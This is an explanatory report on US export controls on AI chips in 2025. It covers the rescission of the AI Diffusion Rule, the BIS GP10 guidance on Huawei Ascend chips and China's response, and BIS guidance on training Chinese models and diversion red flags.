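# The May 2025 rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule by the US Commerce Department

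## What the AI Diffusion Rule required and why it was dropped

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation on exports of the chips used to train and run large AI systems. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last week in office. It expanded a licensing system from China and a few dozen other countries to the whole world. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and later replace it. The announcement did not itself remove the rule from the regulations; the department said it planned to formalise the rescission in a separate regulation.

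### Export controls on chips before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). To export certain goods to certain destinations, a seller must apply to BIS for a licence, which covers a particular export to a particular buyer. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each review an application and vote to deny it or add conditions (Carnegie Endowment, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The EAR often set a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial" for reviewers to start from. They also contain licence exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions.

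The controls apply outside the United States, to resale between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. This matters because factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design.

BIS first controlled advanced computing chips, those powerful enough for large-scale AI work, in October 2022 to target China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including much of the Gulf, because officials suspected that China was buying through intermediaries. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), at the end of 2024 sellers needed a licence for China, for certain other countries of concern, and for any company, wherever located,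 whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS generally applied a presumption of denial to applications for Macau, D:5 countries and their companies, and a presumption of approval to the rest.

That left exports to most of the world uncontrolled. A company in Malaysia or India with no Chinese parent could buy as many chips as it liked. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how Chinese firms could exploit this by having a third company buy the chips or by renting time on them in a foreign data centre.

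### What the rule required

The rule required a licence for advanced computing chips going anywhere in the world, and then gave most buyers some way around the requirement. How easy that way was depended on the buyer's country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists three tiers:

- **Tier 1** held the United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there needed no licence, provided that their ultimate parent also had its headquarters in the tier and that they certified how they would use the chips.
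- **Tier 2** held every country not in the other two, about 120 by most counts: India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among them.
- **Tier 3** held Macau and the D:5 countries, where the presumption of denial continued.

The novelty lay in the middle tier. BIS set its limits there in "total processing performance", a measure of computing power and not of the number of chips, so that a given allowance would buy fewer chips as chips grew faster. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, translated the limits into graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual AI chips. Analysts generally take Nvidia's H100 as the unit. A buyer in the middle tier had four routes:

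| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | Any buyer without a Tier 3 parent | About 1,700 GPUs a year per buyer, outside the country's allowance |
| Ordinary licence | Other buyers | Presumption of approval up to about 50,000 GPUs for the whole country, denial above that; about 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| National validated end user | Approved data centre companies from outside Tier 3 | About 320,000 GPUs over two years, separate from the country's allowance |
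| Universal validated end user | Approved data centre companies from Tier 1 | No fixed number, but at most 25% of the company's AI computing power in Tier 2 and 7% in any one Tier 2 country |

American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Both kinds of approved company had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

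The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could move their weights freely outside Tier 3 if they stored them securely. Everyone else faced a presumption that their license applications would be denied. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the control applied to no existing model.

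BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule itself, took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and some of the data centre security standards had a compliance date of 15 January 2026. BIS said the delay gave companies time to study the rule and comment on it. Companies could use some of the new exceptions and authorisations immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Press accounts often blur these dates. AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* described the rule as "due to take effect Thursday", but the rule had been in effect for four months, and only compliance was due to start that day.

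### The withdrawal, 7 to 13 May 2025

By late April, Reuters reported that officials might replace the tiers with a worldwide licence requirement, eased by agreements between governments. On 7 May, Bloomberg reported that the administration would not enforce the rule, and a BIS spokeswoman confirmed the plan to replace it. The rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic, and would stymie American innovation", she said, and "a much simpler rule" would take its place. *Trump administration to rescind and replace Biden-era global AI chip export curbs* (Freifeld and Bajwa, 2025) adds that officials disliked the tiers, thought the rule "unenforceable" and were still debating its replacement, for which the spokeswoman had no timetable. On 9 May, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the rule "must go", according to *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration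 Says* (Klimasinska, 2025).

The formal announcement has two versions, a release dated 12 May and a web version dated 13 May, which describe the risk of using Huawei's chips differently. In the later one, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and a replacement "in the future". Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, which was the only step that affected it immediately. He called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". BIS issued three guidance documents on chips the same day.

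### The arguments for and against withdrawal

BIS explained its decision in two sentences, saying the rule would have imposed burdensome requirements on companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". It offered no evidence for these claims, but companies and senators had been making the same case at greater length for months.

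Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, had criticized the rule's burden, calling it a "200-plus-page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April that companies would struggle to comply and that the government would find the rule even harder to enforce. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from Senator Roger Wicker's office, gives the full text. CSIS, which had more sympathy for the rule's aims, explained why enforcement would be difficult. BIS would have relied on buyers to report honestly how much of the small-order allowance they had used, and a buyer at its limit could have had another company order for it. BIS would also have needed a running count of every country's remaining allowance, and exporters would have had reason to apply before their deals were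 final to hold a place in the queue.

The Biden White House denied the charge of secrecy, citing ten months of talks with industry, allies and members of both parties in Congress. It also said that most orders fell under the 1,700-GPU exception and that an approved data centre company would need one authorisation instead of many licences. These two points answer the complaint about paperwork better than the one about enforcement. Even Carnegie, which wanted to keep a tiered system, thought the exception too generous, because a buyer could set up several shell organisations and collect an allowance for each. It proposed a limit of about 300 GPUs instead.

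The argument about innovation was really about markets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the rule would help China spread its AI technology as it had once spread its 5G equipment. The senators likewise predicted that the rule would help China win buyers in the middle tier. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected in particular to the 25% and 7% limits, which it saw as a government-imposed shortage of computing power.

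Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, replied in April that Nvidia had "done just fine" because demand for its chips was extraordinary, and that Chinese chips had not caught up in quality or processing power. *Nvidia has done just fine* (Combs, 2025) reports both sides. Buchanan's reply dealt with near-term sales, but Smith was worried about a slower effect. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, covered by the government technology news site MeriTalk, Smith asked how a country could build its infrastructure on a supplier that might not be able to meet its needs. Which of them was right depends largely on how soon China could export good AI chips in quantity, and neither offered a date. Smith wanted the numerical caps removed but supported controls to stop chips reaching China or the wrong users, which is an argument for amending the rule rather than rescinding it.

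The critics' best-supported complaint was about middle-tier status, but BIS could have fixed most of it by adding countries to the top tier. That tier left out Israel, as the senators stressed, and included only some members of the European Union, leaving Poland, Portugal and Greece in the middle tier. The rule's defenders could say that middle-tier countries still had access to large numbers of chips and could double their allowance by agreement. Carnegie nevertheless conceded the point. It wanted the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland in the top tier, and it criticized the rule for not explaining how a country could move up.

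The announcement did not answer the main case for a worldwide rule, which had two parts. The first was diversion, the resale or shipment of chips to users whom Washington had not authorised. Carnegie argued that controls on selected countries shift smuggling to other countries. It said that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and that new controls on Southeast Asia would probably push it on to India or Latin America. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agreed that the rule was too rigid towards allies but expected China to exploit the gaps left by its rescission (FDD, 2025). Sacks disagreed about the danger, citing "a great deal of misunderstanding about the diversion of GPUs".

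The other part concerned where the largest data centres would be built. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries. On 31 July 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to reinstate the provisions that discouraged companies from moving critical AI infrastructure abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

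### The Gulf deals and the licences they still needed

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on 13 May, the day of the announcement, and went on to Qatar and the UAE. Also on 13 May, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a company Saudi Arabia created to build up its AI infrastructure, with several hundred thousand advanced processors over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips. *Trump's Mideast visit opens floodgate of AI deals led by Nvidia* (Shepard, Hawkins and King) lists other deals, including a $10 billion project between Humain and the chipmaker AMD.

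The US was considering a larger plan for the UAE. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported from unnamed sources that the country might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Over the life of the deal, G42 could have bought the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the rule would have allowed it, which is consistent with the rule's ceiling of 320,000 for a national validated end user. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected that G42 had past ties to Huawei and asked for safeguards before any deal.

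Press reports partly document the connection between the trip and the withdrawal. *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions*, by Lai and Hawkins, cited unnamed sources who said that the announcement could come before the trip and that the new policy would probably centre on direct negotiations with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A week later, on 13 May, Sacks told a Saudi-US investment forum in Riyadh that the administration was rescinding the rule and that diffusion was no risk "with a friend like Saudi Arabia", as Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters.

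A common inference is that the administration dropped the rule for the sake of the Gulf deals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that diplomatic concerns "seem to have played an important role" and pointed to the Gulf negotiations. *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, said the administration rescinded the rule "in part to facilitate" exports to the Gulf. Neither cites an official who gave that reason, and the BIS release does not mention the Gulf. The inference is plausible but hardly needed to explain the timing, because the compliance date fell in the same week and the senators had asked for withdrawal before that date.

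Chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed a licence after the withdrawal, because both were among the countries BIS had placed under export controls in 2023, and those controls stayed in force. Most buyers in countries such as India and Poland still needed no licence, because BIS did not enforce the new rule. For the Gulf, the withdrawal removed only the new limits on quantity. Nvidia and Humain could therefore announce a sale in May but could not complete it without BIS's approval.

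The approval took six months, coming on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). The department authorised Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. A GB300 does the work of several H100s, so each approval probably exceeded the 50,000 H100s that the rule would have allowed a whole country under ordinary licences, but it would have fitted within the allowance for a national validated end user. The quantity was small compared with the May plans. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them.

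## The warning against using Huawei Ascend chips

Withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule removed limits on selling American chips abroad. On the same day, BIS made the main Chinese alternative, Huawei's Ascend line of AI chips, riskier to buy. Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions since 2019, designs and sells the chips to compete with Nvidia's. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies in the United States and abroad that using Ascend chips could break US law, even if the buyer had no American connection. BIS based the warning on a combination of three existing parts of the EAR and wrote no new rule.

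### GP10, knowledge and the foreign direct product rule

General Prohibition 10 (GP10) of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance, transport or service an item subject to the EAR "with knowledge that a violation" of the regulations has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with that item. It works somewhat like a law against handling stolen goods, in that someone who had no part in the original violation commits a new one by dealing in the item afterwards. BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the EAR's ten general prohibitions, allows no licence exceptions to this one. A parallel ban in BIS's *Part 764*, which deals with enforcement, also covers negotiating such deals and applies to people outside the United States.

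The EAR defines "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does. The term includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A buyer who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking therefore has knowledge in the legal sense. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, dates this standard in the EAR to 1996 and describes its target as "willful blindness".

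GP10 covers only items subject to the EAR, and most goods from Chinese factories are not. The foreign direct product rule brings some of them in. According to BIS, a foreign-made item can qualify if it is the direct product of certain controlled US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of US technology or software. The rule also sets conditions about the item's destination or the companies involved. Even a transfer within China can then require a US licence. The government first aimed the rule at Huawei in 2020. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, BIS said it wanted to restrict Huawei's ability to use US technology and software to design and make its chips abroad.

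### How BIS gets from a Chinese chip to a US violation

The argument in the guidance has five steps:

1. A chip is powerful enough to fall under control number 3A090, and the company that designed or made it is in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there.
2. The designer probably used US software or technology, or the factory probably used equipment that derives from it. The chip is therefore probably subject to the EAR.
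3. Someone probably needed a BIS licence while designing and producing it.
4. Unless they obtained one, a violation probably occurred.
5. Anyone who uses the chip while aware of that high probability breaches GP10.

According to BIS, a licence was probably required when a Chinese designer sent its design files to the factory, when the factory sent the finished chips to the designer or a seller, and when certain companies on the Entity List took part in the transaction. The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations for which exporters need a special licence. BIS applies this reasoning even if the designer and the factory are both in China.

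BIS cites regulations for each of these points but gives no evidence about how any particular chip was made. Its argument relies on what is generally true of Chinese chipmaking and is strongest for Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019 and designs the Ascend chips itself. An Entity List company therefore takes part in producing every Ascend chip. For a designer that is not on the list, BIS must rely more on the movement of design files and chips. Few Chinese companies are likely to have had the necessary licences, because their applications face a presumption of denial.

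The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips to which the presumption applies, but the warning covers every Chinese chip at the 3A090 level. Before using one, a company should ask its supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology from designer to factory and the transfer of the chip from factory to designer or supplier. If the supplier cannot confirm this, the company can use Part 764, which lets anyone notify BIS of a violation and request permission to deal in the item anyway.

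A court can punish a wilful violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil fines and issue denial orders, which restrict a company's access to goods subject to the EAR. A denial order is probably the most serious threat to a data centre company outside the United States, because it could cut the company off from Nvidia's chips.

BIS had already used GP10 in a similar way against Russia, as *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains. Lichtenbaum is a lawyer at Covington & Burling and a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. BIS had typically applied GP10 to companies that reported their own violations, which then had to stop dealing in the goods until BIS gave permission. In March 2022, however, it began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia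 in apparent violation of US controls. Anyone who later serviced a listed aircraft had notice of the apparent violation. The law firm Freshfields, in *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), compares the Ascend guidance to an "is informed" letter for a whole industry. BIS normally sends such letters to individual companies to tell them they need a licence, as it did with Nvidia over its H20 chip in 2025.

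The Russian precedent is weaker than it looks, though. BIS identified particular aircraft and could point to a flight that each had made. For Chinese chips, it identifies a whole class of goods and infers a violation from how companies usually make them.

### Who would be breaking the law

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister said in a speech that Ascend chips would power a new national AI programme, which would have been their first deployment outside China. Her office later retracted the remark, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*). The day after the speech, David Sacks cited reports of it as a justification for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule.

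On BIS's reading of the law, a Malaysian data centre that installed Ascend servers would clearly breach GP10, which covers buying, storing and running them. The operator would know which chips it had bought and would have learned of the probable violation from the guidance. BIS makes no exception for chips bought before May 2025. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) advised data centres that wanted to comply to stop using any such chips until the supplier confirmed that it already had BIS authorisation or BIS granted it.

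A bank that finances the servers is nearly as exposed, because GP10 covers financing as well as use. Hughes Hubbard notes that BIS specifically warned financial institutions about this in October 2024. The bank's exposure would depend more on what it knew. It would struggle to claim ignorance if the loan agreement mentioned Ascend servers, but a bank that gives a data centre company a general credit line may never learn which chips the company buys.

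The case of a customer who rents Ascend computing over the internet is much less certain, and BIS does not discuss it in the guidance. The customer never owns or holds the chip but runs programs on it, which "use" could easily cover. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials told industry groups that they would treat most activities connected with these chips as raising a GP10 issue. Their two examples were supplying any part that another company will build into a server containing the chip and providing updates for software that supports the chip's use. Running a program on the chip probably counts as using it if updating software counts as servicing it.

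Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this broad reading unclear. A company that supplies a cable or a cooling fan for an Ascend server is arguably not using or servicing the chip, which is the only item tied to a violation. He suggests that BIS publish its interpretation and reasoning. The knowledge requirement would still protect many remote customers, since cloud companies do not always tell customers which chips they use. Without that requirement, the broad reading might cover anyone who asks DeepSeek's chatbot a question, because the Chinese AI company reportedly runs its models on Ascend chips.

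BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains an Ascend chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, "such as destructive testing", to find out what an individual chip can do. A laboratory could therefore buy one chip and take it apart without facing BIS enforcement. If it tested the chip and then kept it for its own computing, it would no longer have it "solely" for analysis. The words "individual IC" (integrated circuit) also leave it unclear whether a researcher could test a large cluster. BIS promises only not to enforce the rule, so the purchase is still unlawful if GP10 forbids it.

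### Objections to the guidance

Companies could object that BIS has imposed a worldwide ban without writing a regulation. Freshfields described the guidance as "effectively requiring a license for any use" of the chips, and an agency would normally amend its rules to create such a requirement. BIS's best answer is that GP10 is already a regulation and that the guidance only informs people of facts relevant to it. But GP10 does not contain the presumption, so a company contesting a penalty could demand that BIS show why the particular chip was subject to the EAR and which licence was missing.

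It is also doubtful that a general notice proves what a particular company knew. Lichtenbaum thinks the guidance effectively settles the matter, because BIS has told the whole industry that a violation is likely. This is persuasive for a large data centre company with export lawyers, but less so for a small firm abroad that has never read a BIS document. Even a firm that has read the guidance learns only that BIS thinks a violation is likely, not where its own chips came from. However, the definition of knowledge is meant to cover people who avoid finding out, and a buyer who reads the warning and asks no questions fits that description well.

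Lawyers expected BIS to rely on this part of the definition more often. Hughes Hubbard thought BIS was preparing for future enforcement. In July 2025, after BIS penalised the chipmaker Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, the export control adviser Huneke said the next case might rest on the high-probability standard. He also warned that the standard "isn't scientific" and that companies should be ready to defend their checks on customers and suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025).

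The supplier check is also hard to complete in practice. To confirm that it had the right licences, Huawei would have to discuss its use of US technology and its arrangements with factories, which it has strong reasons to keep secret. A reseller may not have the information. Most buyers will therefore be unable to get confirmation, so the guidance works as a ban, although BIS presents it as a precaution. A defender of the guidance could reply that this is intended, because a buyer should choose another chip if no one can show that the first was made lawfully. That is a reasonable policy, but it makes the choice between American and Chinese chips depend on paperwork that BIS knows Chinese suppliers are unlikely to have.

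Foreign users can also deny that the United States has any authority over what they do with a Chinese product in their own country. The United States claims jurisdiction over the chips wherever they are because US technology helped to make them. The guidance is unlikely to persuade governments that reject this theory, but companies may comply anyway if they want to keep buying American chips. The threat is weakest against companies that already cannot buy those chips, most of which are in China. Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Undermining Trade Talks With Warnings Against Huawei Chips* reported that Ascend chips were thought to be largely confined to Chinese users in May 2025. The guidance was therefore more likely to limit Huawei's exports than its sales at home.

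### The changed press release and China's response

In its first press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. Within a week it had removed those words and described the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The first version misstated the law, because a user breaches GP10 only if the chip is subject to the EAR and the user has knowledge of a violation. The change brought the press release into line with the guidance, in which BIS warned that use "risks violating" the controls. BIS left the guidance and its list of chips in place, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reported, so the legal risk to companies stayed the same.

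The timing of the guidance made the dispute worse. It came two days after talks in Geneva on 10 and 11 May, where American and Chinese officials agreed on a truce in their trade war. For 90 days, the United States would lower its tariffs on Chinese goods from as much as 145% to 30%, and China would lower its own to 10%.

China first responded on 15 May, when a reporter asked the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) about the "anywhere in the world" wording. According to the ministry's transcript (MOFCOM, 2025), its spokesperson, He Yongqian, called the American announcement "non-market, unilateral coercion" and said that the United States was restricting Chinese chips "under baseless pretexts". She promised "firm measures" but named none, and China continued lifting the retaliatory measures it had agreed to drop, according to AP's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025).

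By 19 May the ministry had noticed the new wording, but it said that the guidance was still discriminatory and that the United States had "seriously undermined the consensus" from Geneva. It had raised the matter through the consultation channel that the two countries set up there. *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, reports that the ministry also accused Washington of trying to interfere with how Chinese companies use Chinese chips inside China. This complaint was accurate, because BIS makes no exception for use in China. On its reasoning, a company in Shenzhen that runs Ascend servers is in the same position as one in Malaysia.

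On 21 May the ministry went beyond protest and warned that any organisation or individual that implements the American measures, or helps to, risks violating Chinese law, including the anti-foreign sanctions law, and "shall bear corresponding legal liabilities" (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). The anti-foreign sanctions law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China. The ministry also argued that the United States was violating international law and denying other countries the right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025).

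A company with business in both countries therefore risked American penalties if it used Ascend chips and Chinese penalties if it refused them because of the guidance. It could still choose Nvidia for price or performance, which gave companies a reason not to mention the guidance when they turned Huawei down. The threat of Chinese penalties also made the supplier check less likely to work, because a Chinese supplier that answered the questions might be helping to implement the American measures.

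On 13 September 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened an investigation into alleged American discrimination against China's chip industry, covering tariffs, export controls and investment restrictions. *商务部公告2025年第50号* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation, lists the May guidance on Ascend chips among the measures it covers. The ministry expected the investigation to take three months, with a possible extension, and said that China would take "corresponding measures" depending on the circumstances.

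## The guidance on training Chinese AI models and on chip diversion

On 13 May 2025, along with the Huawei guidance on Chinese chips, BIS issued two documents about American chips that Chinese companies end up using: a policy statement on training AI models and a guide to help sellers spot diversion. In both, BIS explained how existing rules might apply and created no new licence requirement. Those rules left a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy by using a foreign data centre. BIS did not address the gap directly until 19 November 2026, when it introduced a control on data centres.

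### When training a model requires a licence

Most chip controls depend on the item and its destination. The policy statement instead relies on the catch-all controls in Part 744 of the EAR, which depend on how the item will be used or who will use it. Under these controls, a seller can need a licence even for an ordinary laptop if it knows the laptop is going to a Chinese missile programme.

The statement concerns uses in weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and in military intelligence. WMD here means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The EAR define a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, which is much narrower than the armed forces as a whole.

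In the statement, BIS (2025) determined that access to advanced computing chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" both uses in China and the other D:5 countries. It described three situations in which someone may need a licence:

- A seller supplies chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
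- A cloud provider already has the chips, and they will now go to training models for such companies. The EAR count a change of use or user as an "in-country transfer", even if the chips never leave the building.
- A "US person" provides support or performs "any contract, service, or employment", knowing that this will or may assist such training. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone who is in the United States.

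The third situation does not require a sale, so an American engineer who advises a Chinese laboratory on a training run could fall under it without exporting anything.

In all three situations, the person must also know that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". BIS therefore did not ban training for Chinese companies. A seller that knows its chips will train a model for a Chinese company needs a licence only if it also knows that the model will serve one of the two prohibited uses. As in the Huawei guidance, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

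The second half of this test is hard to meet for a general-purpose model. A language model that answers shoppers' questions could also summarise intercepted messages, and at the time of the sale nobody may know whether it will. BIS could argue that the probability is always high because the Chinese state can call on any company's technology, but it did not do so in the statement. It referred only to "potential", whereas in the Huawei guidance it told companies that a violation had probably occurred. A seller who reads the statement learns that military use is possible, not that it is highly probable. The condition is met mainly when the customer's identity makes the intended use clear, for example if the customer develops software for a Chinese signals intelligence unit.

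In its press release of 13 May, BIS warned about the use of American chips for "training and inference" of Chinese AI models, whereas the statement covers only training. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot's users, so a data centre that runs a Chinese company's chatbot is outside the three situations. The operator may still need a licence if it knows that a military-intelligence unit is using the chatbot, because the catch-all controls do not distinguish between training and inference.

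The more serious threat to a foreign data centre comes near the end of the statement, where BIS said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" WMD or military-intelligence uses for Chinese companies, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". That removes the protection of the knowledge condition. A company can follow the law and still lose its supply of American chips, because BIS may list companies for acting against US security or foreign policy interests. BIS did not say how much training, or for whom, would lead it to list a company.

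### Red flags and customer checks

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is mainly for companies that sell chips and servers. It lists eleven new red flags, which are signs that a buyer may be hiding the real user or destination. Many describe a front company. The buyer may give a residential address but order more chips than one person could use, or its address may be that of a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. It may have almost no presence online, or an English website that differs suspiciously from the version in another language. It may also decline to say where it will install the chips or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

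Two of the flags concern data centres. One is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers it is ordering, since the servers may be going somewhere else. The other is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China.

Two more flags cover customers that received no advanced computing chips before October 2022 and customers whose purchases rose significantly after that date. BIS first restricted sales to China that month, so a new or suddenly larger customer elsewhere might be buying for a Chinese one. But worldwide demand for AI chips also rose sharply around then, so the two flags together describe most of the industry's honest customers. A seller can learn little from them without other warning signs.

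BIS also recommended that sellers check new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. Sellers should look up when the customer was founded and who owns it, ask whether the order fits its business, and get a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use. A data centre should confirm in writing that it can run the servers, and BIS advised sellers to visit the site or send an independent auditor.

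Under the BIS guidance, a seller should look harder at any data centre that can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, because such a site could give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power for training. BIS did not convert this figure into a number of chips, but it can be roughly estimated. An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, or about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the rest of the server, so 10 megawatts of servers is about 7,700 H100s. If the 10 megawatts must also cover cooling and other losses, and these add 30%, the number falls to about 5,900. Nvidia's newest chips have more computing power but draw more electricity. At an assumed 1.9 kilowatts each, the range would be about 4,000 to 5,300 chips.

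A site of this size is large enough for serious training. If the H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, a typical rate for large training runs, they would take 12 to 18 months to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights.

The red flags are not themselves legal requirements, but a seller that ships without looking into one gives officials evidence of knowledge, which can help to prove a violation. Under older BIS guidance, a seller that notices a red flag has to look into it. If the answers remove the suspicion, the seller can go ahead; otherwise, it should hold off or ask BIS. BIS warned in both May documents that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

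One red flag, a cloud provider's refusal to discuss its users, suggests that some of them are Chinese. It is weak evidence, however, that any of them works for military intelligence. BIS also suggests that cloud providers sign a statement that they are not giving Chinese companies access to chips for training, whether or not the training is for military use. The law does not require an assurance that broad, but BIS adds that refusing to sign may itself be a red flag. A provider that lawfully gives Chinese customers such access cannot honestly sign. Sellers who follow the advice strictly will turn away business that the EAR permit, which BIS may well have intended.

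### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent orders 8,000 H100s from an American server maker. It plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese online retailer, which will use them over the internet to train a language model. The table shows how each fact would have affected the server maker under the two May 2025 documents.

| What the seller knows | Does this fact create a licence requirement? |
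|---|---|
| The buyer is Malaysian and has no Chinese parent | No |
| The site can run more than 10 megawatts of servers | No, but the seller should check it more closely |
| The buyer will rent chips to a Chinese company | No, but it is a red flag |
| The Chinese company will train a model on them | No, but it meets half of the test in the policy statement |
| The model will serve a Chinese military-intelligence unit | Yes |
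| The buyer will ship the chips on to China | Yes |

If the seller asks about the customer and learns that the retailer wants a shopping assistant, it can ship the servers. If it does not ask, officials may treat it as knowing that a Chinese company will train a model on the chips, but that knowledge meets only half of the test. The data centre is in much the same position when it signs the rental contract, except that it must also consider the Entity List. The retailer buys no chips, but if it had bought them through a Malaysian subsidiary, the ultimate parent test would have applied.

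The gap had existed since at least January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, a position it reaffirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these. The policy statement updated the earlier opinions only by pointing to the catch-all controls.

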